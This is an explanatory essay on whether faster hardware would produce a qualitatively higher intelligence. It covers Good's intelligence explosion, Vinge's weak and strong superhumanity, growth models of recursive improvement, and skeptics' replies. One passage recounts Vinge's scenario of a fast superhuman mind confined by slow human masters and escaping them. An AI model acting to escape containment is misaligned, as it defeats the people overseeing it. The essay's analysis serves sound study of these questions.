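# Skeptical arguments against the technological singularity: whether faster hardware would produce a higher intelligence

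## The singularity, and the difference between a faster mind and a better one

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence improves itself so quickly that human affairs change beyond prediction. The idea took its present form in a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. Many forecasts of its date, including Vinge's, start from the growth of computing power. Skeptics answer that more speed and memory do not by themselves make a machine more intelligent. To judge that answer, one has to distinguish a mind that does what people do in much less time from one that does what people cannot do at all, since "superhuman" can mean either.

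### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
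3. Those machines can design better ones in their turn.
4. The outcome is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

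The argument for a singularity depends mostly on the step from one better machine to an unending series of them. The reasoning seems to be that the first machine is a better designer than the people who built it, so it should design something better than they did, and its successor should in turn design something better still. This doesn't establish how large each improvement would be, or whether the improvements would shrink. "Better" is also vague, since a machine that is faster than its predecessor but otherwise identical counts as better. A long series of such machines would be a speed explosion, in which each generation is faster than the last but no cleverer.

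Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he still judged it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. He based this on the human cortex, which he put at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all operating at the same time. He qualified the argument, since reliable electronic parts might need less duplication than neurons do. Strictly, the argument is about how much computing a mind needs, not what kind of mind results.

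He treated memory similarly. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the early 1960s could already store that many. He found human recall, the ability to bring up the relevant item at the right moment, close to magical, and he did not expect storage capacity alone to produce it.

Good's view of imagination partly supports both sides. He wrote that a chess player working with a computer does well because the machine is faster and more accurate, while the person is more imaginative. But he added that much of what passes for imagination in chess is routine to a master, so a machine following routines might look imaginative even to its own programmer.

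In the article's one remark linking intelligence to spending, Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would give them an ultraintelligent one. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure. His remark is an early and very bare version of the assumption that the skeptics reject, that more of the same machinery takes a mind from the human level to well above it.

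### Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a "singularity" in human history decades before Vinge's essay. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased him as saying that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and he wanted to reserve the word for the creation of intelligence greater than human. Without that, in his view, the future would hold a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

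Vernor Vinge listed four ways the singularity might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his forecast on hardware's steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

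His main analogy is also about speed. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running those simulations even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

Later in the same essay, Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better one. Some engineers hoped to keep a superhuman machine safely confined, so he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge called this kind of advantage weak superhumanity, meaning a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human's. Strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed". He could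 not say precisely what it would be like, but he suspected that the difference was profound, and he illustrated it with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He also complained that many speculations about superintelligence assume only the weak kind.

Vinge's essay, which made the singularity famous, already contains the distinction its critics rely on, and it describes how its forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which might put computers of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, or if the philosophical objections to machine thought were sound, hardware would stop improving early in the new century because nobody could automate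 the design work. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up".

### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, replaced Vinge's pair with three forms.

- **Speed superintelligence** does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a copy of a human brain running as software. At ten thousand times normal speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
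- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A scientific community many times larger and much better organized than the present one would be an example.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The nearest available example is a comparison, a mind that stands to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals.

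Speed superintelligence is the same as weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence is the clearest case of strong superhumanity. Collective superintelligence is harder to classify, because Vinge guessed that a strongly superhuman mind would itself be a society of very competent parts. A thousand ordinary chemists can finish a project that none of them could finish alone, but there may be no single chemist among them who understands anything new in kind.

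The collective form matters here because of how hardware has developed. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980. Ordinary processors reached that speed only around 2000, and their clock rates have not risen much since the mid-2000s. Chips have improved mainly by doing more operations in parallel, which Good thought necessary. "Faster hardware" today therefore often means more operations per second in total, which an owner can use to run one mind faster, run a larger mind, or run many copies.

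### What a millionfold speed-up gives

A year of 365 days has 31,536,000 seconds, so a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one lives through a subjective year in about 31.5 seconds of clock time and a forty-year career in 21 minutes.

Such a mind has all the advantages of extra time. It can read the whole literature of a subject before a human colleague finishes a page, check every step of a proof ten times, and follow a thousand wrong leads to the end without missing a deadline. In any contest with people, it has years to consider each move. It can do all this without being cleverer than a competent person, and Vinge's prisoner shows how dangerous it could still be.

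The outside world does not speed up when this mind does. The mind waits 114 subjective years for a one-hour experiment and 23 subjective days for a person who takes two seconds to answer a question. Speed helps most where thought does not have to wait for anything, as in pure mathematics, and much less where someone has to grow cells or run a clinical trial.

Speed by itself also doesn't add to what a mind can hold or grasp. If no human-level mind could follow an idea in any length of time, one running a million times faster couldn't either. Vinge also suspected that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a millionfold speed-up, three thousand years pass in about 26 hours. Elsewhere in the essay he gave a weakly superhuman mind a few weeks of outside time before it burned out. At the same speed-up, three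 weeks would be more than 57,000 years of its own time. Both figures are guesses, but on either one a mind that is only fast would reach its limit within weeks of outside time.

One reply is that a person with ten thousand years to spend might invent notations, instruments and habits of thought that let them understand things they couldn't at the start, or might work out how to build a better mind than their own. Much of the dispute is over whether extra time leads to extra ability in this way.

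### Who said in 2026 that it had begun

In 2026, several leaders of the main AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close, but they did not all mean the same thing by the word.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". Hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he used the word for an era. At Stanford that week, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he defined it more exactly as the period in and around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, which he expected within a few years. He used "foothills" to mean that the climb had started and much work remained.

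Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasted this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman's singularity has no such visible break. He had already declared in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started", while adding that people would go on loving their families and swimming in lakes much as before. But on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he put humanity only "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

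Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest account. He told an audience of economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that the singularity was here, and he published the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He quoted Vinge, but his working definition was about pace: AI systems speed up science and technology as a whole until people struggle to keep up. As evidence he cited AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely, and an almost tenfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce.

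A runaway of the kind Good described would need more than this. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds stronger successors with little human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. A strongly superhuman mind could produce the acceleration Clark described, but in principle so could very many competent minds of human quality working fast. An observer who measures only the pace of progress cannot tell which of the two is producing it. In this respect, Clark's definition is closer to the sense Vinge attributed to von Neumann than to Vinge's own.

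### Three claims that people run together

Talk of the singularity often slides between three claims, each of which needs its own support:

- Hardware will keep getting faster.
- Faster hardware will give a qualitatively higher intelligence, meaning a mind that can do or understand things a human-level mind could not, even with much more time and memory.
- That intelligence will improve itself without limit.

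The claim about hardware concerns engineering, energy and money, and someone can fully accept it while expecting only faster machines. A qualitatively higher intelligence might also arrive without faster hardware, if somebody found a better design for existing hardware. And a mind well above the human level might find its successor too hard to build, so there would be a higher intelligence but no intelligence explosion.

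The skeptical arguments examined here challenge the step from faster hardware to a higher intelligence. They apply to unlimited self-improvement only where it depends on that step. If added speed only makes a machine faster, Good's series of machines can continue indefinitely, each faster than the last, without producing a mind that understands more than its makers could have understood with enough time.

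## The case that faster hardware leads to higher intelligence

Most careful defenders of the singularity accept that faster hardware is not in itself a higher intelligence, but they argue that it leads to one in two stages. First, machines that do research would improve hardware much faster than people can. People or machines could then use the resulting abundance of fast thought to design better minds.

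### The speed loop

The first stage goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American theorist of machine learning who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where modern AI research began. In the mid-1980s, the work of at most a few thousand people was halving the price of computing about every four years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once machines could do that work too. A fixed budget would buy more machine researchers every year, and the extra researchers would bring the price down faster. Once there were as many machine researchers as human ones, the price would halve every two years.

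He put the idea into two equations. In them, *c* is the size of the computer science community (people and machines together), *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1.

- d*c*/d*t* = *R x*: the community grows by whatever the budget buys.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*: computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Setting *A* to 0.173 reproduces the four-year halving when *c* is 1.

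Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because the growth rate depends on the square of *c*, *c* becomes infinite on a definite date, a pattern mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. If the rate were proportional to *c* itself, growth would be exponential and *c* would always remain finite.

If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy a machine community as large as the human one, and the date falls just over four and a half years after the start. With a tenth of that spending, the date falls about eleven years after the start, and with a hundredth, a little over twenty-one. At Solomonoff's rough prices and a budget of ten million dollars a year, the start would be about 2025.

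He didn't believe in the infinity. When one turns up in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had held only because engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and transistors with integrated circuits. His belief that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend was only a faith based on past performance. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

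The better-known version of the loop has faster researchers instead of more of them. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began with the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. If the researchers are programs, he reasoned, the rule becomes "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work," meaning years as the programs experience them. The first doubling after machines reach the human level takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the two after that in six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

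Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) noted in *The Singularity* that Yudkowsky had stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, still considered this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He wrote that the laws of physics probably rule out an actual infinity, but that computers are so far below the physical limits that reaching those limits would be a fair approximation to one.

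### When each doubling is harder than the last

Yudkowsky's loop assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each one instead needs *g* times as much as the one before, then doubling *n*, counting from 0, needs 2*g*ⁿ years of work at the original speed. By then the researchers are 2ⁿ times as fast, so the doubling takes 2(*g*/2)ⁿ calendar years.

| *g* | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | What happens |
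|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years | Infinitely many doublings within 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | Infinitely many doublings within 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Steady doublings, no runaway |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

Even if research gets harder at every step, the feedback loop will still accelerate as long as the difficulty grows by less than a factor of two per doubling. Showing only that progress is getting harder therefore doesn't rule out this acceleration.

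Chip research gives a rough estimate of *g*. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites economists who studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the beginning. Forty-three years is about 21 doublings, so *g* is about 1.14. Thorstad offers the eighteenfold rise as evidence against a singularity, but in the loop a *g* of 1.14 only postpones the infinity from 4 years to about 4.7.

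The figure doesn't help the loop's defenders much either, because it describes transistor counts rather than clock speeds, so it fits Solomonoff's growing crowd of researchers better than Yudkowsky's accelerating ones. The past value of *g* may not last. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Nobody knows what *g* will be when engineers can't shrink them any further.

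The loop argument also assumes that every part of the work speeds up along with the researchers. Thorstad borrows a point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and one-tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the work happens outside a computer. If a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, goes on building and testing things in the physical world, the time per doubling shrinks towards ten weeks but no further. Growth never becomes infinite, but five doublings a year is still a 32-fold annual increase. If factories and machinery take up a full year of each cycle, doublings never come more often than once a year, about twice the historical pace.

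### From a faster mind to a better one

If the loop works, it produces a huge amount of very fast human-level thought, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Proponents need a further argument to show that this would lead to a qualitatively better mind.

Bostrom argued that any of his three forms of superintelligence could, in time, develop the technology to create the other two. He called this their indirect reach and held that it is the same for all three, and even for present-day humanity if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Their direct reach, meaning what each can do as it stands, differs. A fast mind is suited to long chains of steps that must be done in order, while a large group of minds is suited to work that can be divided into parts. Bostrom suspected that neither could directly solve some problems, because nobody can check their steps one at a time or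 because they require concepts too deep or complicated for people to use. A fast mind would solve those problems indirectly, by first building a mind that could solve them.

The argument that faster hardware leads to higher intelligence holds only if a human-level mind can work out how to build a better one given enough time. Proponents can point to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Chalmers argues that people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. But his argument is about reaching human-level intelligence, and going beyond it may require understanding that no amount of extra time would provide.

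Adding more minds might also lead to a higher intelligence. Bostrom imagined a planet like Earth with a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton, about 700,000 such people would be alive at once. He suggested that if the inhabitants kept finding better ways to think together, they might eventually become a single mind, turning the collective form of superintelligence into the quality form. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, places less weight on numbers alone, arguing that a single mind of comparable speed should be able to do anything the crowd can, without having to explain its thinking to others.

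Solomonoff had made a related suggestion in an afterthought to his 1985 paper. He argued that scientists have to share ideas through speech and writing, which give them very poor access to one another's wordless concepts, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to do much more than *n* times as much science, and thought that two experts would do better sharing a head than sharing a room. He gave no measurements, but the afterthought is one of the few places where a proponent explains how more hardware would change what a mind can do, and not just how fast it works.

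### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers gave the second stage its most careful form. He stipulated that a gain in speed with no other relevant change doesn't count as a gain in intelligence, so a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. He also thought that software, not hardware, was the main obstacle to human-level AI. The argument itself has three premises:

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
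2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is that, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The second premise depends on how the first human-level machine is built. Chalmers wants it built by what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since engineers can refine the algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain into software doesn't qualify, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. The copied brain is the clearest example of what faster hardware alone can do, and in Chalmers's account it needs some other method to get above the human level. A large group of fast copies might find that method themselves.

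Chalmers supports the third premise with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, it can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent again, and the successor can do the same. He combines this with the speed loop. If machines need two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, then infinitely many generations pass within four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence exceed any finite level.

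He also saw that the gains might shrink, with a 10 percent gain making possible only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If gains stay at 10 percent, the hundredth generation is almost 14,000 times as intelligent as the starting point, but if they halve each time, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above it, however many generations follow. The speed explosion is identical in both cases and is over in four years, so the second case produces an extremely fast mind with only a modest gain in intelligence.

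These percentages assume a scale on which intelligence can rise by 10 percent, but there is no agreed scale. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so it matters only for scales that match ordinary judgments about who is more intelligent. He also offered a version that doesn't refer to intelligence. It requires two abilities. The more a person or machine has of the first, the better they are at building systems that have more of it. Chalmers's example is programming. The second is an ability that people care about and that rises with the first.

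### An explosion seen from inside and from outside

Hutter imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world whose computing power grows without limit. He considered different ways of using the extra power and asked who would notice the increase.

If faster hardware speeds up everything in the virtual world equally, the inhabitants can't tell, because their thoughts and surroundings keep pace with each other. If they can observe the physical world, they see it slow down and eventually stop, and its people seem slower but no less intelligent. Outside observers see the virtual world speed up. For a while they can record what the inhabitants do and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually the activity looks like noise to them, partly because efficiently compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. Neither group has seen anything become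 more intelligent, despite the speed explosion.

If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, each one has the same limits as before. The society may invent things faster and become more intelligent as a whole, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant. Hutter saw no clear evidence that a group's intelligence keeps increasing as the group gets larger.

In the remaining case, which is closest to a fast machine in the ordinary world, the mind speeds up but its surroundings don't. The mind has more time to think about each thing it observes, and Hutter expected this to improve its decisions. He regarded such reflection as a key aspect of intelligence. He added that there might be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, however long they think.

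Whether the extra thinking helps also depends on the program. Some algorithms give better answers the longer they run, and in simple, well-defined settings a few of them reach the best possible answer. On harder problems, especially ones that involve learning, many stop improving while their answers are still mediocre. Some tasks also limit how well anyone can do. In a world of only tic-tac-toe games, a speed explosion would change nothing, because perfect play is already easy. Hutter doubted that people are near such a limit in the real world, but he couldn't rule it out.

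Under his analysis, proponents can still argue that speed improves decisions, though it is not the same as decision quality, when the mind has enough information, a program that uses the extra time, and a task with room for improvement. A speed explosion would not guarantee any of these conditions.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants more than most critics do, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he says no one has given a good reason to expect intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate through many powers of ten. He considers such growth so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, though he doesn't call it physically impossible.

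Fast growth often stops, and he gives the example of population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. The curve described the past well, but it reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Research, too, tends to slow down. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones are caught first. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described this happening in that field. The discoverers made some graphene, attached a few wires and won a Nobel Prize. Within several years, a publishable experiment required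 stacking large, flawless sheets with other materials and then destroying the surface they had been built on, without leaving a blemish. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the people working on it, so machine researchers would face it as well.

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. Chalmers wrote that Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and it can't show that the pattern continues. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may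 have been more intelligent than Turing but didn't design computers.

In Bostrom's model, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into it (its "optimization power") divided by the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence (its "recalcitrance"). If effort rises in proportion to the machine's own intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He based this on the history of computing, in which capacity had doubled about every eighteen months with what he treated as roughly constant effort. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level before the end of the eighteenth month, and then becomes infinite.

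Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteenfold instead of staying constant, and that the doubling was in hardware rather than intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains on measures such as chess ratings, as Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had also observed.

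His answer about constant effort is the weaker of the two. Bostrom's assumption of constant effort amounts to a *g* of 1, and replacing it with the historical 1.14 barely changes the runaway in hardware. His point about what doubled is stronger because it concerns the step from hardware to intelligence. Anyone who argues that intelligence rises with hardware has to say how much intelligence a given improvement in hardware produces, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom does so.

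### Whether shrinking gains add up to much

Even if every generation of machines is better than the last, the gains might add up to very little. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed limit. Suppose it starts with an intelligence of 1, the first improvement adds ½, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, approaches 2 but never passes it. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, built mostly by hard human work and without runaway self-improvement.

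In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied that diminishing returns don't imply a limit. The terms of the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, also keep shrinking, but their sum grows without bound. He added that a machine that gets better at research might find bigger improvements as it goes, in which case the returns needn't diminish at all.

The mathematics is right, but the harmonic series grows very slowly. A machine whose gains followed it would need about 12,400 generations to become ten times as intelligent as it was at the start, and more than 10⁴³ to become a hundred times as intelligent. At one generation per second, the first 12,400 would take under three and a half hours. But even at a billion generations per second, reaching a hundredfold would take vastly longer than the present age of the universe. So if gains shrink in this way,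 a speed explosion could carry a machine well past its starting point, after which its intelligence would almost stop growing even though it had no formal limit.

Neither author offers evidence that machine intelligence follows his series. The exchange shows only that "diminishing returns" is too vague to settle the question, since the outcome depends on how fast the returns diminish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* frames the question as whether returns to software research are above or below one, which data could answer. Returns above one mean that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles how much the software gets out of the same hardware. Returns of exactly one correspond to a *g* of 2 in the speed loop, the line between runaway and steady growth. Software research can also proceed without first building a chip factory,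 although training each new system still takes time.

Another of Walsh's objections, which he thought one of the strongest, was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, he wrote, but this had not improved the methods used to train them. People had improved those methods, with difficulty. Yampolskiy answered that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. But he agreed that whether intelligence can be raised in this way was still speculation, and called this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He also conceded to the skeptics that a system that acquires more memory or faster processors performs better but doesn't become better at improving itself. For that it would have to invent a new kind of memory or, more likely, a new algorithm.

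### The loop in 2026

AI programs contributed almost nothing to AI research when Walsh wrote, but ten years later they were writing much of the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, by 2026 programs generated three-quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers reviewed it. Engineers working with AI agents had also finished one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. At Anthropic, researchers' code output rose almost tenfold, as Clark reported in October. Programming was Chalmers's own example of an ability that might be self-reinforcing, so a proponent would hope to see figures like these.

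They measure how much code people and programs produce, however, not how quickly AI improves. If writing code takes up 40 percent of the time in a research project, making it instantaneous speeds up the whole project by a factor of only about 1.7. People still have to decide what to try, wait for training runs and work out what the results mean.

Even a large speed-up in research might not make AI improve any faster. If the research is getting harder, a lab needs more and more effort to keep improving its models at the same rate, and AI could supply that extra effort without raising the rate. When *g* is 2 in the loop, researchers keep getting faster while progress stays steady. Progress would look just as steady if AI contributed very little and the lab spent more.

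Spending has grown. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, more than three times as often as computing speed doubles at the start of Yudkowsky's loop. Companies get much of that growth by buying more chips, which is not self-improvement by Yampolskiy's definition.

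## The argument that speed alone is not enough

The skeptics' favorite example comes from Vinge, who believed in the singularity. To explain how strong superhumanity would differ from the weak kind, he asked readers to imagine a dog that thought extremely fast. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he wrote, clearly expecting the answer to be no. He meant that a mind of a higher kind would be as far beyond a fast human as a person is beyond a fast dog. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk, he still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

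Vinge also mentioned, as a farfetched possibility, that someone might build the equivalent of a human mind on hardware much weaker than a brain, if they were willing to let it be slow. Such a mind might take a month to understand a joke that a dog's mind would never understand, however fast it ran.

In a 1997 post to an internet mailing list, *Re: Genius dogs*, Anders Sandberg distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time, and argued that speeding up a mind improves only the second. He wrote that a dog whose brain was copied into software would "remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". Yudkowsky replied on the same list that the answer depends on the definition of intelligence. A fast dog is no smarter, but it is superintelligent if intelligence is measured in computing operations per second.

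### From a question to an argument

Walsh turned Vinge's question into what he called the "fast thinking dog" argument. He used it against people who point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue and that its advantage doubles about every two years. He answered that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quoted the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

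Pinker's remark came with a list of imagined futures that never arrived, such as domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. The list is a good reason not to take a forecast on trust, but it doesn't explain what intelligence requires besides processing power. Walsh went a little further. He agreed that faster computers had helped AI by letting programs learn more quickly and from more data, and he expected them to keep helping, but he denied that speed alone was enough.

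Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A dog's mind, however fast it ran, would never arrive at human insight.
2. So extra speed does not turn every mind into one of a higher kind.
3. A human-level machine stands to a higher intelligence as the dog stands to a person.
4. So extra speed would not turn a human-level machine into a higher intelligence.

Nobody has tested the first premise, but the abilities of ordinary dogs give it some support. According to IEET's *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans*, the average dog understands about 165 words, and on adapted children's tests dogs do about as well as a two-year-old. A child soon passes that level, but a dog may live another ten years in a house full of talking people without passing it, which suggests that lack of time isn't what limits the dog.

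The second step follows from the first and refutes the claim that speed improves every mind, but few careful proponents make that claim. To reach the conclusion about machines, a skeptic also needs the third premise, which neither Vinge nor Walsh defends.

### Whether a human-level machine is like the dog

People use extra time in ways that dogs can't. They write down what they learn, build instruments that let them observe more, and do research, including research on minds. Dogs make almost no progress over a thousand years. Human brains have hardly changed in the past thousand years, but people have gone from copying manuscripts by hand to building computers.

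This difference makes speed far more useful to a human-level mind than to a dog. It doesn't show that speed would produce a higher kind of mind, since human minds were able to learn everything people learned in those thousand years. Proponents hope that research would eventually lead to a design for a better mind. Walsh objects that this reasoning is circular, because people may or may not be intelligent enough to design a machine that could start a runaway increase in intelligence, and saying that they are special because they can doesn't show that they can. He is right, but a skeptic who assumes that people, like dogs, are not intelligent enough is also assuming the answer.

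Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated a better test case than the dog. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagined a simulation of Albert Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, he said, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson thought anyone would call that superintelligent.

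Pinker answered that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster hardly helps. If each added assumption doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search cover only ten more assumptions. Scientists succeed by searching the right small region, which Pinker attributed to the quality of a mind rather than its speed. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because his simulated Einstein already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it was sped up.

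Aaronson is right about the discoveries Einstein made, but it is harder to say whether the fast Einstein would keep making them. The physicist behind the blog 4gravitons pointed out in *Einstein-Years* (2022) that the 76 years Einstein lived are some evidence. After his great discoveries, he spent decades on a unified theory and made no useful progress. The physicist attributes this to Einstein's background rather than his age. His background and interests were right for certain problems, but once he had solved them, the same background led him down a path that didn't work. Another thousand years might have brought no more progress.

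In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replaced Einstein with a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Davis wrote that if this man were sped up a thousandfold, one would expect thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs, although his IQ might have been as high as Einstein's. The example makes the same point as Vinge's dog but avoids the doubtful premise, because the scientist is already human. It still rests on intuition. Hal Finney, another member of the 1997 mailing list, had the same intuition about average people and relativity, but he also proposed a way to check it, which was to give an average person hard puzzles from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society, with no time limit.

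However, both thought experiments speed up only one person. *Einstein-Years* concedes that a century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the modern theory of particles, and that Einstein working alone for a century would not have found it. A fast simulation of a whole scientific community, with new people arriving as the old ones get stuck, would avoid this problem. The comparison with the dog is therefore fairly plausible for a single fast mind with fixed habits, but much weaker for a large and varied population of fast minds.

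### The missing program

If the dog doesn't lack time, it must lack something else, and one possibility is the right program. A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. If two such computers run the same program on the same input, with no deadline, the faster one gives the same answers sooner. The answers depend on the program. Early chess computers were far simpler than a dog's brain, but they could play chess because somebody had written a program for it.

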